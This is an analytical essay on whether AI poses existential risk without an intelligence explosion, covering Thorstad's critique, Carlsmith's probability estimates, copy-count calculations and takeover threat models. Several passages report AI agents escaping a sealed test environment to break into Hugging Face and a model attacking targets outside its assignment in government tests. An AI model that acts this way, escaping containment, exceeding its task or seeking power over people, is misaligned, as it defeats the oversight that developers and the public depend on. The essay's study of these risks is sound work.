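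If growth levels off near human level, no single system will be far more capable than the best people. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists several reasons why progress might stop early, including an upper bound on intelligence and the difficulty of developing better learning algorithms. It also includes the objection that advocates of the singularity treat human level as a special threshold, after which self-improvement takes off. If human level is not special, however, we have no particular reason to expect either an explosion to begin there or progress to stop there.

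Even if the hypothesis is false, the total amount of work that AI does could keep growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while total AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. If AI labour equalled human research labour and then doubled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, total research effort would grow about seventeenfold in five years, compared with 28% for human effort alone growing at 5% a year. A limit on the ability of each system would not prevent this growth, although each additional system might contribute less than the one before.

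The last case, in which AI never does research well, would prevent recursive self-improvement from starting. People would have to produce any large gap through their own research, probably more slowly. The strictest form of this case is already hard to believe, because AI systems write code for their successors and have found better algorithms. A milder version is still possible, in which AI does most of the routine work but never learns to choose good research directions. Neither version would make AI safe, because a system that is bad at research could still be very good at breaking into computers or persuading people.

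### Weak and strong versions

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson think critics of the hypothesis have focused on a stronger claim than the case for concern requires. In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), they describe the hypothesis as predicting a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, and they distinguish a weak version from a strong one. They think the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has stronger arguments for it, and faces less convincing objections.

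If everything that would make the strong version of the hypothesis true would also make the weak version true, the weak version must be at least as probable. The claim that the weak version is nearly as worrying needs more support, because the changes that make a hypothesis more probable can also remove the parts that made it alarming.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the same philosophical criticisms, accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable. But it defends the idea that recursive self-improvement might quickly change the capabilities of AI models enough to matter for safety.

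A sixteenfold rise in capability that then levels off could still be serious. Suppose a company has tested its monitoring on one system and found that it works. If the next system is sixteen times as capable and arrives before the company can repeat the tests, the monitoring may fail, whether or not growth continues to a thousandfold. A short, rapid rise could therefore be nearly as worrying as an explosion for anyone who relies on testing. But it gives less support to the claim that a single system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, because evading one company's monitoring is much easier than dominating the world.

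Thorstad objects to the label "weak singularity hypothesis". In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025, he complained that people online had begun to defend a hypothesis by that name. As he describes it, this hypothesis still predicts that AI will improve until it reaches general intelligence, but drops the claims about accelerating growth and intelligence orders of magnitude above the human level. He called it "an entirely different claim" and said that people were using the word "weak" to back out of what they had said before. He did not name a paper, so his description may not fit Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's version.

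He is right that the definition he borrowed from the 2012 anthology *Singularity Hypotheses* includes both accelerating growth and a discontinuity in human history. But people have used "singularity" more loosely than he suggests. *From AGI to ASI* observes that they now commonly use it for the result of any rapid takeoff.

The label matters less than whether people use evidence for one claim to support another. Evidence that AI will improve quickly for two years does not support a prediction that it will become a thousand times more intelligent than people. Thorstad is therefore right to ask for a separate discussion of the weaker claim. But his objections to the stronger claim don't settle that discussion, since most of them concern growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas may have little effect on a short rise, and Thorstad himself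 says that diminishing research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people already know.

### Three hurdles for arguments without an explosion

Some writers have tried to show that AI poses an existential risk without relying on the singularity hypothesis. Thorstad commends these efforts, since he thinks the hypothesis is improbable, but he says they face three hurdles that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument did not.

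A slower rise in AI capabilities makes it harder to explain how an AI system could form a singleton. Bostrom acknowledges that a slower takeoff gives other projects more time to compete for power and gives humanity more time to learn about AI and respond. This is a serious problem for an argument that combines steady growth with a takeover by one system, but less of a problem for arguments in which many systems gradually take over work and decisions, because those arguments do not need a singleton.

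The second hurdle is to show that AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe without the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom describes. Thorstad's example is a 2021 argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which relies instead on more ordinary abilities such as hacking, coordination, social influence, and access to money and weapons. Thorstad thinks that Carlsmith says too little about how these abilities would let AI permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Financial disasters, manipulation and misfired weapons would be terrible, but they would not be enough to do that. For comparison, he says experts increasingly agree that even using every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

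The comparison with nuclear weapons shows how hard it would be to kill everyone, but it is less useful for judging loss of control. An existential catastrophe does not have to kill everyone. AI systems might cause one by permanently preventing people from governing themselves, even if most people survived. AI systems could also respond to what survivors did after an attack, which nuclear weapons cannot do. Neither point shows that AI could take over, but both suggest that destructive power is only part of what we need to measure.

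In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left a sealed environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) reports experts' view that a singularity has not begun, because today's systems neither improve themselves repeatedly nor exceed human intelligence. The first reason needs some qualification, since AI now does part of the research that improves AI. Still, the incident shows that AI systems can break out of human restrictions without an intelligence explosion. It is much weaker evidence that they could disempower humanity, because breaking into one company is very different from defeating every government that might respond.

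In the interview, Thorstad described the second hurdle as having to explain where AI's extraordinary powers would come from without a singularity. An intelligence explosion would explain them, even if it is improbable. Other possible explanations include ordinary human research, large numbers of AI copies, and institutions that hand power to AI, and each needs its own evidence.

The remaining hurdle Thorstad raises is urgency. If the danger is far away, safety work on today's systems may be of little use, just as safety methods for older, logic-based expert systems might not help with neural networks. Later generations will also know more, have more money to spend on the problem and, if things go well, face fewer other urgent problems, such as extreme poverty.

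Even without an intelligence explosion, the danger could be near, since human-level AI could still arrive within a few years. A distant danger could matter less to a donor with a limited budget and still be just as likely in the long run.

Thorstad says the hurdles apply only to the extent that an argument assumes slower progress, less powerful systems or a more distant threat, and an argument may assume one of these without the others. The hurdles therefore shift the burden of proof but don't refute the arguments. AI systems without superpowers might be able to take over even if nobody has shown that they could. But the burden matters, because people who gave loss of control a high probability because they expected an intelligence explosion can't simply keep the same probability once they stop expecting one.

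Some people who explain the danger without the singularity hypothesis may still rely on it later in their argument. They believe that existential risk is high now and will fall by several orders of magnitude if humanity survives this century, a view philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad says the most popular argument for this view relies on AI becoming so intelligent so quickly that it can protect humanity from every other danger.

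How long extinction risk stays high affects how much the far future adds to the case for reducing it now. If the risk is 20% this century and then falls almost to zero, eliminating this century's risk raises the chance of surviving for a thousand years from about 80% to almost 100%. If the risk stays at 20% every century, eliminating this century's risk raises that chance only from about 11% to 13%. The 20% figure is illustrative, and Thorstad thinks the risk is much lower. The calculation also matters little to people who mainly want to protect those alive today, because a 20% risk this century would be reason enough to act.

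### How much risk is left

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion, and that the chance of a global loss of control is 50% with an explosion and 5% without one. The total risk is then

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.095

or 9.5%. If we rule out the explosion, 5% remains. Anyone who worried about a 9.5% risk would probably still worry about a 5% risk. Thorstad argues for low confidence in the hypothesis rather than for its impossibility, and lowering the chance of an explosion from 10% to 1% would leave a total of 5.45%.

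After that, the size of the risk depends almost entirely on the 5%. A critic who could reduce that number to 0.1% would reassure people far more than one who disproved the explosion and changed nothing else. So the dispute depends on the risk without an explosion, to which Thorstad's hurdles are relevant but most of his objections to accelerating growth are not.

The 5% is itself an average over very different futures. The next table divides it up, again with invented numbers.

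| Outcome | Chance of the outcome | Chance of losing control in that case | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 10% | 50% | 5.0 points |
| Acceleration that levels off above human level | 30% | 10% | 3.0 points |
| Steady growth | 30% | 4% | 1.2 points |
| Growth that levels off near human level | 20% | 1% | 0.2 points |
| AI never does research well | 10% | 1% | 0.1 points |
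| All outcomes | 100% | | 9.5 points |

How much risk remains depends on why we reject the singularity hypothesis. Suppose we learn that a physical limit will stop self-improvement before it becomes an explosion, but only after AI has far surpassed people. The 10% for an explosion then moves to the second row, and the total risk becomes 5.5%. Suppose instead we learn that research gets harder so quickly that no acceleration is possible and growth levels off near human level. Both the 10% and the 30% then move to the fourth row, and the total falls to 1.9%.

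Anyone using Thorstad's objections to estimate risk therefore has to decide both whether each obstacle would eventually end an intelligence explosion and how early it would take effect.

### How the arguments changed

Thorstad started planning his reply to the singularity hypothesis around 2021, when he thought it was already becoming less popular. In the Into AI Safety interview, he recalled that people had begun to see it as a very strong claim with little data behind it. Other arguments for worrying about AI, and the evidence for them, were getting better. He chose to answer the older argument because Chalmers and Bostrom had defended it in enough detail for an academic reply.

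The older approach is still prominent in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). The review treats self-improvement as an instrumental goal of almost any artificial general intelligence, and one that could lead to an intelligence explosion. It also reports objections, including Theodore Modis's complaint that Kurzweil's evidence for a singularity lacked scientific rigour.

Thorstad names Ajeya Cotra (2020), Carlsmith (2021), and Richard Ngo and Adam Bales as writers who tried to argue for existential risk without the hypothesis. Carlsmith, for example, had to list the ordinary abilities that would let AI systems gain power and say how the systems could use them, instead of deriving great power from a theory of self-improvement.

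People who expect a gradual takeoff also have an argument against a sudden jump. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, before it does so dramatically. If this is right, people should see weaker forms of the feedback loop before the strongest one, which makes Bostrom's scenario of a single software insight that produces superintelligence less likely. The argument does not rule out an explosion, though, because a hyperbolic curve also passes through every level on its way up.

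The possibility of an intelligence explosion has remained part of the debate, and some recent work treats it as a question about measurable returns to research. As a result, a safety plan can take an explosion seriously without assuming it will happen. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states four background assumptions and treats one of them, acceleration, separately from the other three.

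The DeepMind researchers see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI at human level. They find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030 and that automated research will set off a runaway feedback loop. Finally, they assume approximate continuity, which means that general capabilities will not make large jumps when inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually.

Each assumption affects the plan. Since people have trouble supervising systems more capable than themselves, the researchers want AI to help with supervision. Because powerful AI might arrive soon, they focus on safety measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. If progress accelerates, there would be little time to notice and solve new problems, so AI might have to do more of the safety research too. If progress is continuous, developers can test their methods on each generation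 and prepare for the next few increases in scale, so they don't need a method that works at every level of capability.

The plan covers AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves new risks from superintelligence for later work. It addresses harm serious enough to significantly damage humanity, a lower threshold than existential catastrophe. The case for the plan therefore depends on weaker claims than Carlsmith's argument does, and its reasons for preparing would still apply if AI never became far more capable than the most skilled people.

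The continuity assumption is compatible with acceleration because it doesn't limit progress per year. Suppose that every tenfold increase in inputs brings one step in capability, and that a step has usually taken three years. If automated research cut this to three months, AI would still pass through every step, but twelve times as fast. The DeepMind researchers could then find that no step was too large for their methods, but that each new step arrived before they had finished testing the previous one.

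## Arguments for overwhelming capability without an explosion

If AI research never speeds itself up, something else has to explain how AI systems could become powerful enough to take control from people. One possible explanation is supercapability, meaning far greater than human skill at the tasks that bring power. Another is what Bales and colleagues call supernumerosity, meaning power that comes from the number of AI copies running rather than the ability of any one copy.

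Both explanations require that AI could win against human opposition, an ability it wouldn't need if people handed over power willingly. Neither assumes that AI systems are conscious or have humanlike beliefs and desires. Supercapability doesn't require general intelligence to be a single thing, since a system could be superb at strategy, engineering and persuasion and mediocre at everything else.

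### Growth past the human level

The argument that ordinary progress will lead to supercapability has four premises:

1. Human ability is not a limit on what machines can do.
2. The inputs that have improved AI so far, such as computing power and better algorithms, will keep growing.
3. This growth will take AI far above the human level at tasks that help an agent gain power.
4. A system that far above people could overpower them.

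The claim that human ability is not a limit is easy to defend. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares brains with computers. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs about two billion cycles in the same time. Signals cross the brain at hundreds of metres a second, while optical links carry them at 300 million. A brain must fit inside a skull, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These figures don't measure intelligence, because a processor cycle and a firing neuron do different amounts of work. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if evolution, under such tight constraints, had reached the highest ability possible for any physical system.

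Because AI systems are software, developers can also copy a system together with everything it has learned, while each new human expert has to learn the field from the beginning. The copies can then learn different things and share them with each other. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems as well as individual ones.

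The inputs have grown quickly for a decade. According to the same paper, each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same amount. Together, these factors multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the paper rounds down to ten. At that rate, a thousandfold rise would take three years.

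Spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts yearly capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion already. Five more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $98 trillion, nearly the output of the world economy. But even if spending stayed constant, better hardware and algorithms would raise effective compute 4.5-fold each year, so a thousandfold rise would take about 4.6 years. This growth is exponential and does not require AI to speed up its own development.

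How much the extra computing power would increase capability is much less certain, since capability might still rise only linearly. *From AGI to ASI* also warns that developers may run out of high-quality training text later this decade. It describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating systems, and recursive self-improvement. The argument could therefore still hold if self-improvement levelled off, as long as at least one of the other routes worked.

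Passing human ability is also much easier than passing it by a wide margin. A system 20% better than the best human negotiator would exceed the human level without having anything like a superpower. *From AGI to ASI* sets a very high bar for superintelligence. The system would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The absence of a ceiling at the human level makes such a system possible, but it doesn't show when one might arrive or guarantee that any of the routes leads to it.

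In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Unlike the argument in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, this claim does not assume an intelligence explosion. It applies equally to a superintelligence that people reach by steady progress. Someone who rejects the singularity hypothesis may think such a superintelligence is less likely to be built soon, but still has to answer the claim that everyone would die if it were built.

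AI might also gain a decisive advantage before any explosion began. AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, points out that a takeover would come first if AI systems became better than people at taking power before they became better than people at designing AI. When he wrote, AI could do very little programming, so it was reasonable to guess that designing AI might be one of the last skills it acquired. Programming has since become one of its strongest skills, which makes that order less likely than it seemed.

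His argument also offers some reassurance, because a system that tried to take over without an explosion would exceed people by a smaller margin. Its attempt would be more likely to fail, and containment would be more likely to work. Several AI systems might also gain an advantage over people without gaining one over each other.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument does not require a superintelligence. He says he focuses less than some earlier writers on recursive self-improvement, very rapid gains in capability, or one actor coming to dominate the world. The systems he describes need to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or military and political strategy. They must also plan in pursuit of objectives and understand reasonably well what they could gain by having power over people.

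He estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying these estimates gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
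| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, such as over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the result as roughly 5% in April 2021 and called it highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI could not explain the whole increase through the first premise alone, because even certainty that such systems will be possible by 2070 would raise the total only to 7.9%. But small increases in several premises could explain it, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12%.

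Halving any of the six probabilities halves the total, so the premises matter equally in the arithmetic. The disempowerment premise differs from the others in how much has to happen after the harm described in the row above it. A trillion dollars was about 1% of the world economy's yearly output when Carlsmith wrote. A terrible year of fraud, sabotage and computer failures might cost that much and people could still recover, whereas disempowerment means that they never regain control.

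In Bostrom's argument, the explosion explained how AI could get from causing harm to ruling the world, because it would give one system an advantage nobody could resist. Carlsmith has to explain this step by less dramatic abilities and the combined effect of many systems. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's probabilities for his first four premises and the last should put the overall probability at about 0.3% if they think there is only a 2% chance that the harm would grow into disempowerment, and at about 13% if they are certain that it would.

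Thorstad objects that abilities such as hacking and social influence would not be enough. This objection applies to the disempowerment premise and has some historical support. Large states have had skilled hackers, trillions of dollars, propaganda and nuclear weapons, but none has come close to controlling the world.

The best reply is that states have weaknesses that AI systems might not share. A government depends on people who can refuse orders or change sides, and its rivals can think roughly as well and as fast as it can. Carlsmith makes a related point about companies, which can do far more than any individual but still depend on human abilities and follow human values in important ways. AI systems could also use one kind of success to achieve another. For example, they could spend money on computing power to run more copies of themselves, which could earn more money.

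Power-seeking agents would also resist people's attempts to stop them and undo the damage. Carlsmith contrasts this with radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. This explains how ordinary abilities could add up to something much more dangerous, but not whether people would stop the process in time. Carlsmith's 40% is therefore a judgement about a kind of conflict that has never happened.

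### How many copies could run

The number of AI systems in such a contest is easier to estimate than their skill. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines an AI system that can do more or less anything a remote worker can do at a computer, and estimates how many copies its developer could run after training the first.

A developer could run many copies of a system it has trained, because training takes far more computation than running one copy. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that each copy then uses 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the size of the US armed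 forces, including reserves.

The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If the developer's computers did all the training in three months, they could run about 1.3 billion copies at once.

Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computation that human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the brain. His figure for the computation needed to run a copy is a tenth of her central estimate, and his training figure is ten times her central estimate of the computation available in 2036. Using her central figures for both would reduce 300 million copies to 3 million. He answers that her central assumptions also imply that human-level AI would arrive later, when there would be more computing power to run the copies.

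We can now redo the calculation with hardware that exists. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI ran its models on computing power equal to about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which was enough for about 10^25 operations a day. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the company's whole fleet at the end of that year at about 1.7 million H100s, or 3.5 times as many. If each copy needs as much computing power as in Karnofsky's calculation, a fleet of that size could run about 4 million copies at once.

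Epoch AI also has a method based on tokens, which are words or parts of words, rather than on the brain. It starts from an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 processed about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through the equivalent of 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining this method with the brain-based one gives a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

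| Hardware | Running cost | Number of AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training computation, spread over a year | 10^14 operations a second | About 300 million |
| OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 | 10^14 operations a second | About 4 million |
| OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 | About 25 million |

The last row scales Epoch AI's median up to the larger fleet, and its interval would run from about 1.4 million to over a billion. The estimate assumes that OpenAI would stop all training and experiments and use every chip to run the model. Epoch AI counts eight-hour working days, while Karnofsky's copies work around the clock, so the 25 million workers would be about 8 million in his units.

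Existing hardware could therefore run far fewer copies than Karnofsky imagined, though still more than the number of people any company employs. These copies could not do everything a person can, since the figures cover only tasks that GPT-5 could already perform. The hundreds of millions of copies Karnofsky describes, able to do nearly all remote work as well as humans, did not exist at the end of 2025.

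Overwhelming capability could come about without an explosion. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the 25 million workers would become 5 billion in just under four years on a constant budget, matching the world's working-age population. The researchers warn that growth would be slower if more advanced systems each needed much more computing power, or if companies used the extra capacity for research.

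Speed could add to the effect of numbers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, though he adds that the physical world or other software may hold them back. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power. But that projection depends on large gains in efficiency during a year in which AI automates research, so it is poor evidence for what would happen without an explosion.

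Large numbers of AI systems are dangerous only if the systems work together. Karnofsky assumes they would, because he wants to know whether AI could defeat humanity if it tried. Some people expect a balance of power, since many companies and governments will have their own AI systems. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the systems had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate with one another. He is right, but whether they would cooperate is what is in dispute. Millions of copies of one model might well share goals, but systems from rival developers might not. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated without being told to, but they all came from one company.

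People could also switch the computers off. Karnofsky thinks that a large population of AI systems could probably find human allies, hide what it was doing, or obtain servers that nobody could easily shut down. He compares the danger to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, which suggests that AI systems' lack of bodies may matter less than it seems to. But unlike the people on another planet, AI systems would start out on hardware that belongs to their opponents. A larger population would also be harder to hide until it had secure computers of its own.

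### From intelligence to power

Bostrom's comparison between humans and gorillas suggests that intelligence brings power. Carlsmith finds the same argument about chimpanzees suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

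Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, objects in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that human power seems to depend heavily on tools, knowledge and institutions built up over generations. Humanity's power does not come from any individual's intelligence, so an AI system that is more intelligent than one person is not necessarily more powerful than humanity. Grace adds that people might keep up with AI agents by using AI tools that have no goals of their own, and that people have better reason to trust one another than to trust AI agents.

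However, AI systems would not have to build a civilisation from nothing. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and AI agents can use the same software, markets and laboratories as people. Carlsmith notes that non-human agents could also form groups and create technology. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that one brilliant system on a sealed computer could take over by thinking, but weaker against millions of systems that already work inside companies and governments, because they would have access to much of what people have accumulated.

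An AI system with access to resources doesn't own them, so people can take that access away. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment, and argue that people should focus on limiting power. A company can give a very capable system few permissions, monitor it and require approval for important actions. Capability could then grow a great deal without a similar growth in power.

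Because capability and power are distinct, supercapability alone is a poor predictor of disaster. But capability and power stay separate only while the restrictions hold. A system that is good enough at breaking into computers or persuading its supervisors can gain power that nobody gave it. How long people can prevent this depends on whether those abilities grow faster than the defences against them.

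#### Limits on prediction

Another objection is that even unlimited intelligence can't do some things well. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases this objection on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on the place's past weather. Greater intelligence can't remove this problem, because no measurement is perfectly precise.

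According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold every time the ball hits a round bumper, and almost ten millionfold after ten hits. If a player knew the starting position to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the uncertainty after ten hits would be wider than the table. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by fewer than nine hits.

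AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses games to show that the room for improvement above human ability varies. Almost anyone can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. Chess had plenty of room, and computers have beaten the best people since 1997. Neither people nor machines can plan several bounces ahead in pinball. If gaining power resembles pinball more than chess, passing the human level will bring less of an advantage than the argument from supercapability assumes.

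This is a convincing objection to some takeover stories. In one that AI Impacts describes, a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in a later conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends with deadly nanofactories. No intelligence could plan that chain, because each step depends on too many unpredictable people and events.

Chaos might also limit manipulation. An AI could try to simulate a person's brain, test thousands of messages on the simulation and send whichever worked best. But some brain activity seems chaotic, and uncertainty at the level of neurons typically grows in less than a second. Where that activity affects what a person does, even the best possible copy of the brain would soon behave differently from the original. AI Impacts suggests that rules of thumb may be the best way to predict people, and that there may be a fairly low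 limit on how well anyone can control another person.

Most plans do not depend on long-range forecasts, though. A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that a sensible system would look for plans that didn't rely on predicting unpredictable things. A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that the more an agent can control outcomes, the less it needs to forecast them. A good pinball player reacts when the ball comes back instead of planning ten bounces ahead, and a machine could react faster. Generals have won wars without knowing how each battle would go.

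Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman are more optimistic that people could compete with AI. They argue that intelligence matters most for short-term goals and that people making long-term decisions rely more on rules of thumb. Swedish data seem to support them, since doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, a chief executive with AI advisers might do as well as an advanced AI running a company.

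AI Impacts doubts this conclusion. Chief executives may have lower scores because they need charisma as well as intelligence, and more intelligence could still be useful to them. People are also bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. Chaos therefore probably makes a superintelligence's advantage smaller than it looks, but not close to zero.

*From AGI to ASI* lists difficulties besides prediction that would affect any intelligence, including the time it takes to run experiments and build things. A superintelligence that needed a new weapon or factory would have to wait for materials to arrive and machines to work. The delay gives people a chance to notice, but it constrains an AI less if it can use weapons, factories and computers that already exist.

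### What tests of 2026 measured

Tests of hacking and persuasion bear on these disputes more directly than measures of general intelligence do, because an AI could use either ability to gain power. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks. The Next Web reports that the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026).

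The result is evidence of how the system behaves as well as what it can do, because a system that attacks targets nobody gave it is exceeding the limits of its task. It therefore bears on Carlsmith's premise about harmful power-seeking, although exceeding those limits does not prove that a system seeks power. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during the test, so the percentages do not measure how often the released product would behave this way. A completed attack in a simulation also doesn't show what the model could do once real companies and governments responded.

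Permanently disempowering humanity would take much longer than one attack. METR's time-horizon estimates are unreliable above 16 hours, and a takeover would probably involve months of planning against opponents who kept changing their defences. Success at short tasks makes it more plausible that AI could take part in such a campaign, but most of the uncertainty in Carlsmith's disempowerment premise is about what happens over those months.

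Evidence on persuasion challenges the view that AI has little room to surpass human experts. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Chaos may limit how far people can be controlled, but professional persuaders had not reached that limit.

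Narayanan and Kapoor had made the narrower prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. A donation costs the giver money, but someone who cares about the cause may be glad to have made it. Persuading someone to donate is also very different from persuading an engineer to help an AI escape, so the donation result doesn't show whether AI would be three times as good at that.

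An AI no more persuasive than a human canvasser could still have an advantage through supernumerosity, or sheer numbers. A canvasser talks to one person at a time, while a company could run a million copies of the AI at once. If one conversation in a thousand persuaded someone to help the AI, a million conversations would produce a thousand helpers.

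## Losing control through competition and delegation

People could lose control of AI even if no system were far ahead of the others. One project might have a modest lead at a time when that is enough, or many AI systems might act together. People might also hand over power gradually, because AI does the work better and their competitors already use it.

### When a modest lead is enough

A sudden takeoff could give an AI system a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets its holder dominate the world. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that a system could also gain this advantage without a sudden takeoff if its ability to attack in some area exceeded people's ability to defend. He imagines a system that is better at biological warfare than people are at defending against it, but only moderately good at production and logistics. It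 could devastate human society and then take over the abandoned factories, even if it were no better than people at anything else.

Sotala borrows the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that defenders have to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. If a defence stops 99% of attacks, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attacks will get through. But Schneier also thinks society usually wins because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it, so one successful attack would fall far short of a takeover.

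An AI would need to be able to run power stations and factories itself before it destroyed civilisation, unless it expected people to destroy it anyway and so had little to lose. Its need for human-run infrastructure protects people at present, but one reader of Sotala's post pointed out that this protection weakens as people automate more of that infrastructure. The AI's plan would also depend on its goals. A system that cared only about calculating digits of pi could accept any number of deaths, while one that wanted living people to be happy would need a gentler plan and probably more skill.

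If capability doubles every d months, a project that is L months ahead is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival. A one-year lead therefore makes a project twice as capable if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every four months, which is close to the rate at which METR's time horizon has doubled since 2023.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead | Advantage from a one-year lead | Lead needed for a tenfold advantage |
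|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 40 months |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 20 months |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 13 months |

Whether an eightfold advantage is decisive depends on the contest. If the odds of winning a conflict equal the ratio of the two sides' capabilities, a project with a twofold advantage over one rival would win two times in three, and a project with an eightfold advantage would win eight times in nine. But if a project faced ten such rivals at once and their capabilities simply added up, they would be 1.25 times as capable as a leader with an eightfold advantage over each of them, and five times as capable as a leader with a twofold advantage. In contests with a threshold, such as finding a security flaw before the defender repairs it, even a twofold advantage might be enough.

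In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) starts from a prediction by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo still gives at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage. He notes that new types of warship repeatedly made whole fleets obsolete, and he thinks Germany in 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. If a thirty-year lead was enough in the industrial era, he argues, a lead of four months to three years should be enough at 10 to 100 times the speed. The German example overstates the advantage, because an army sent back to 1910 would soon run out of fuel and spare parts that the older economy could not supply.

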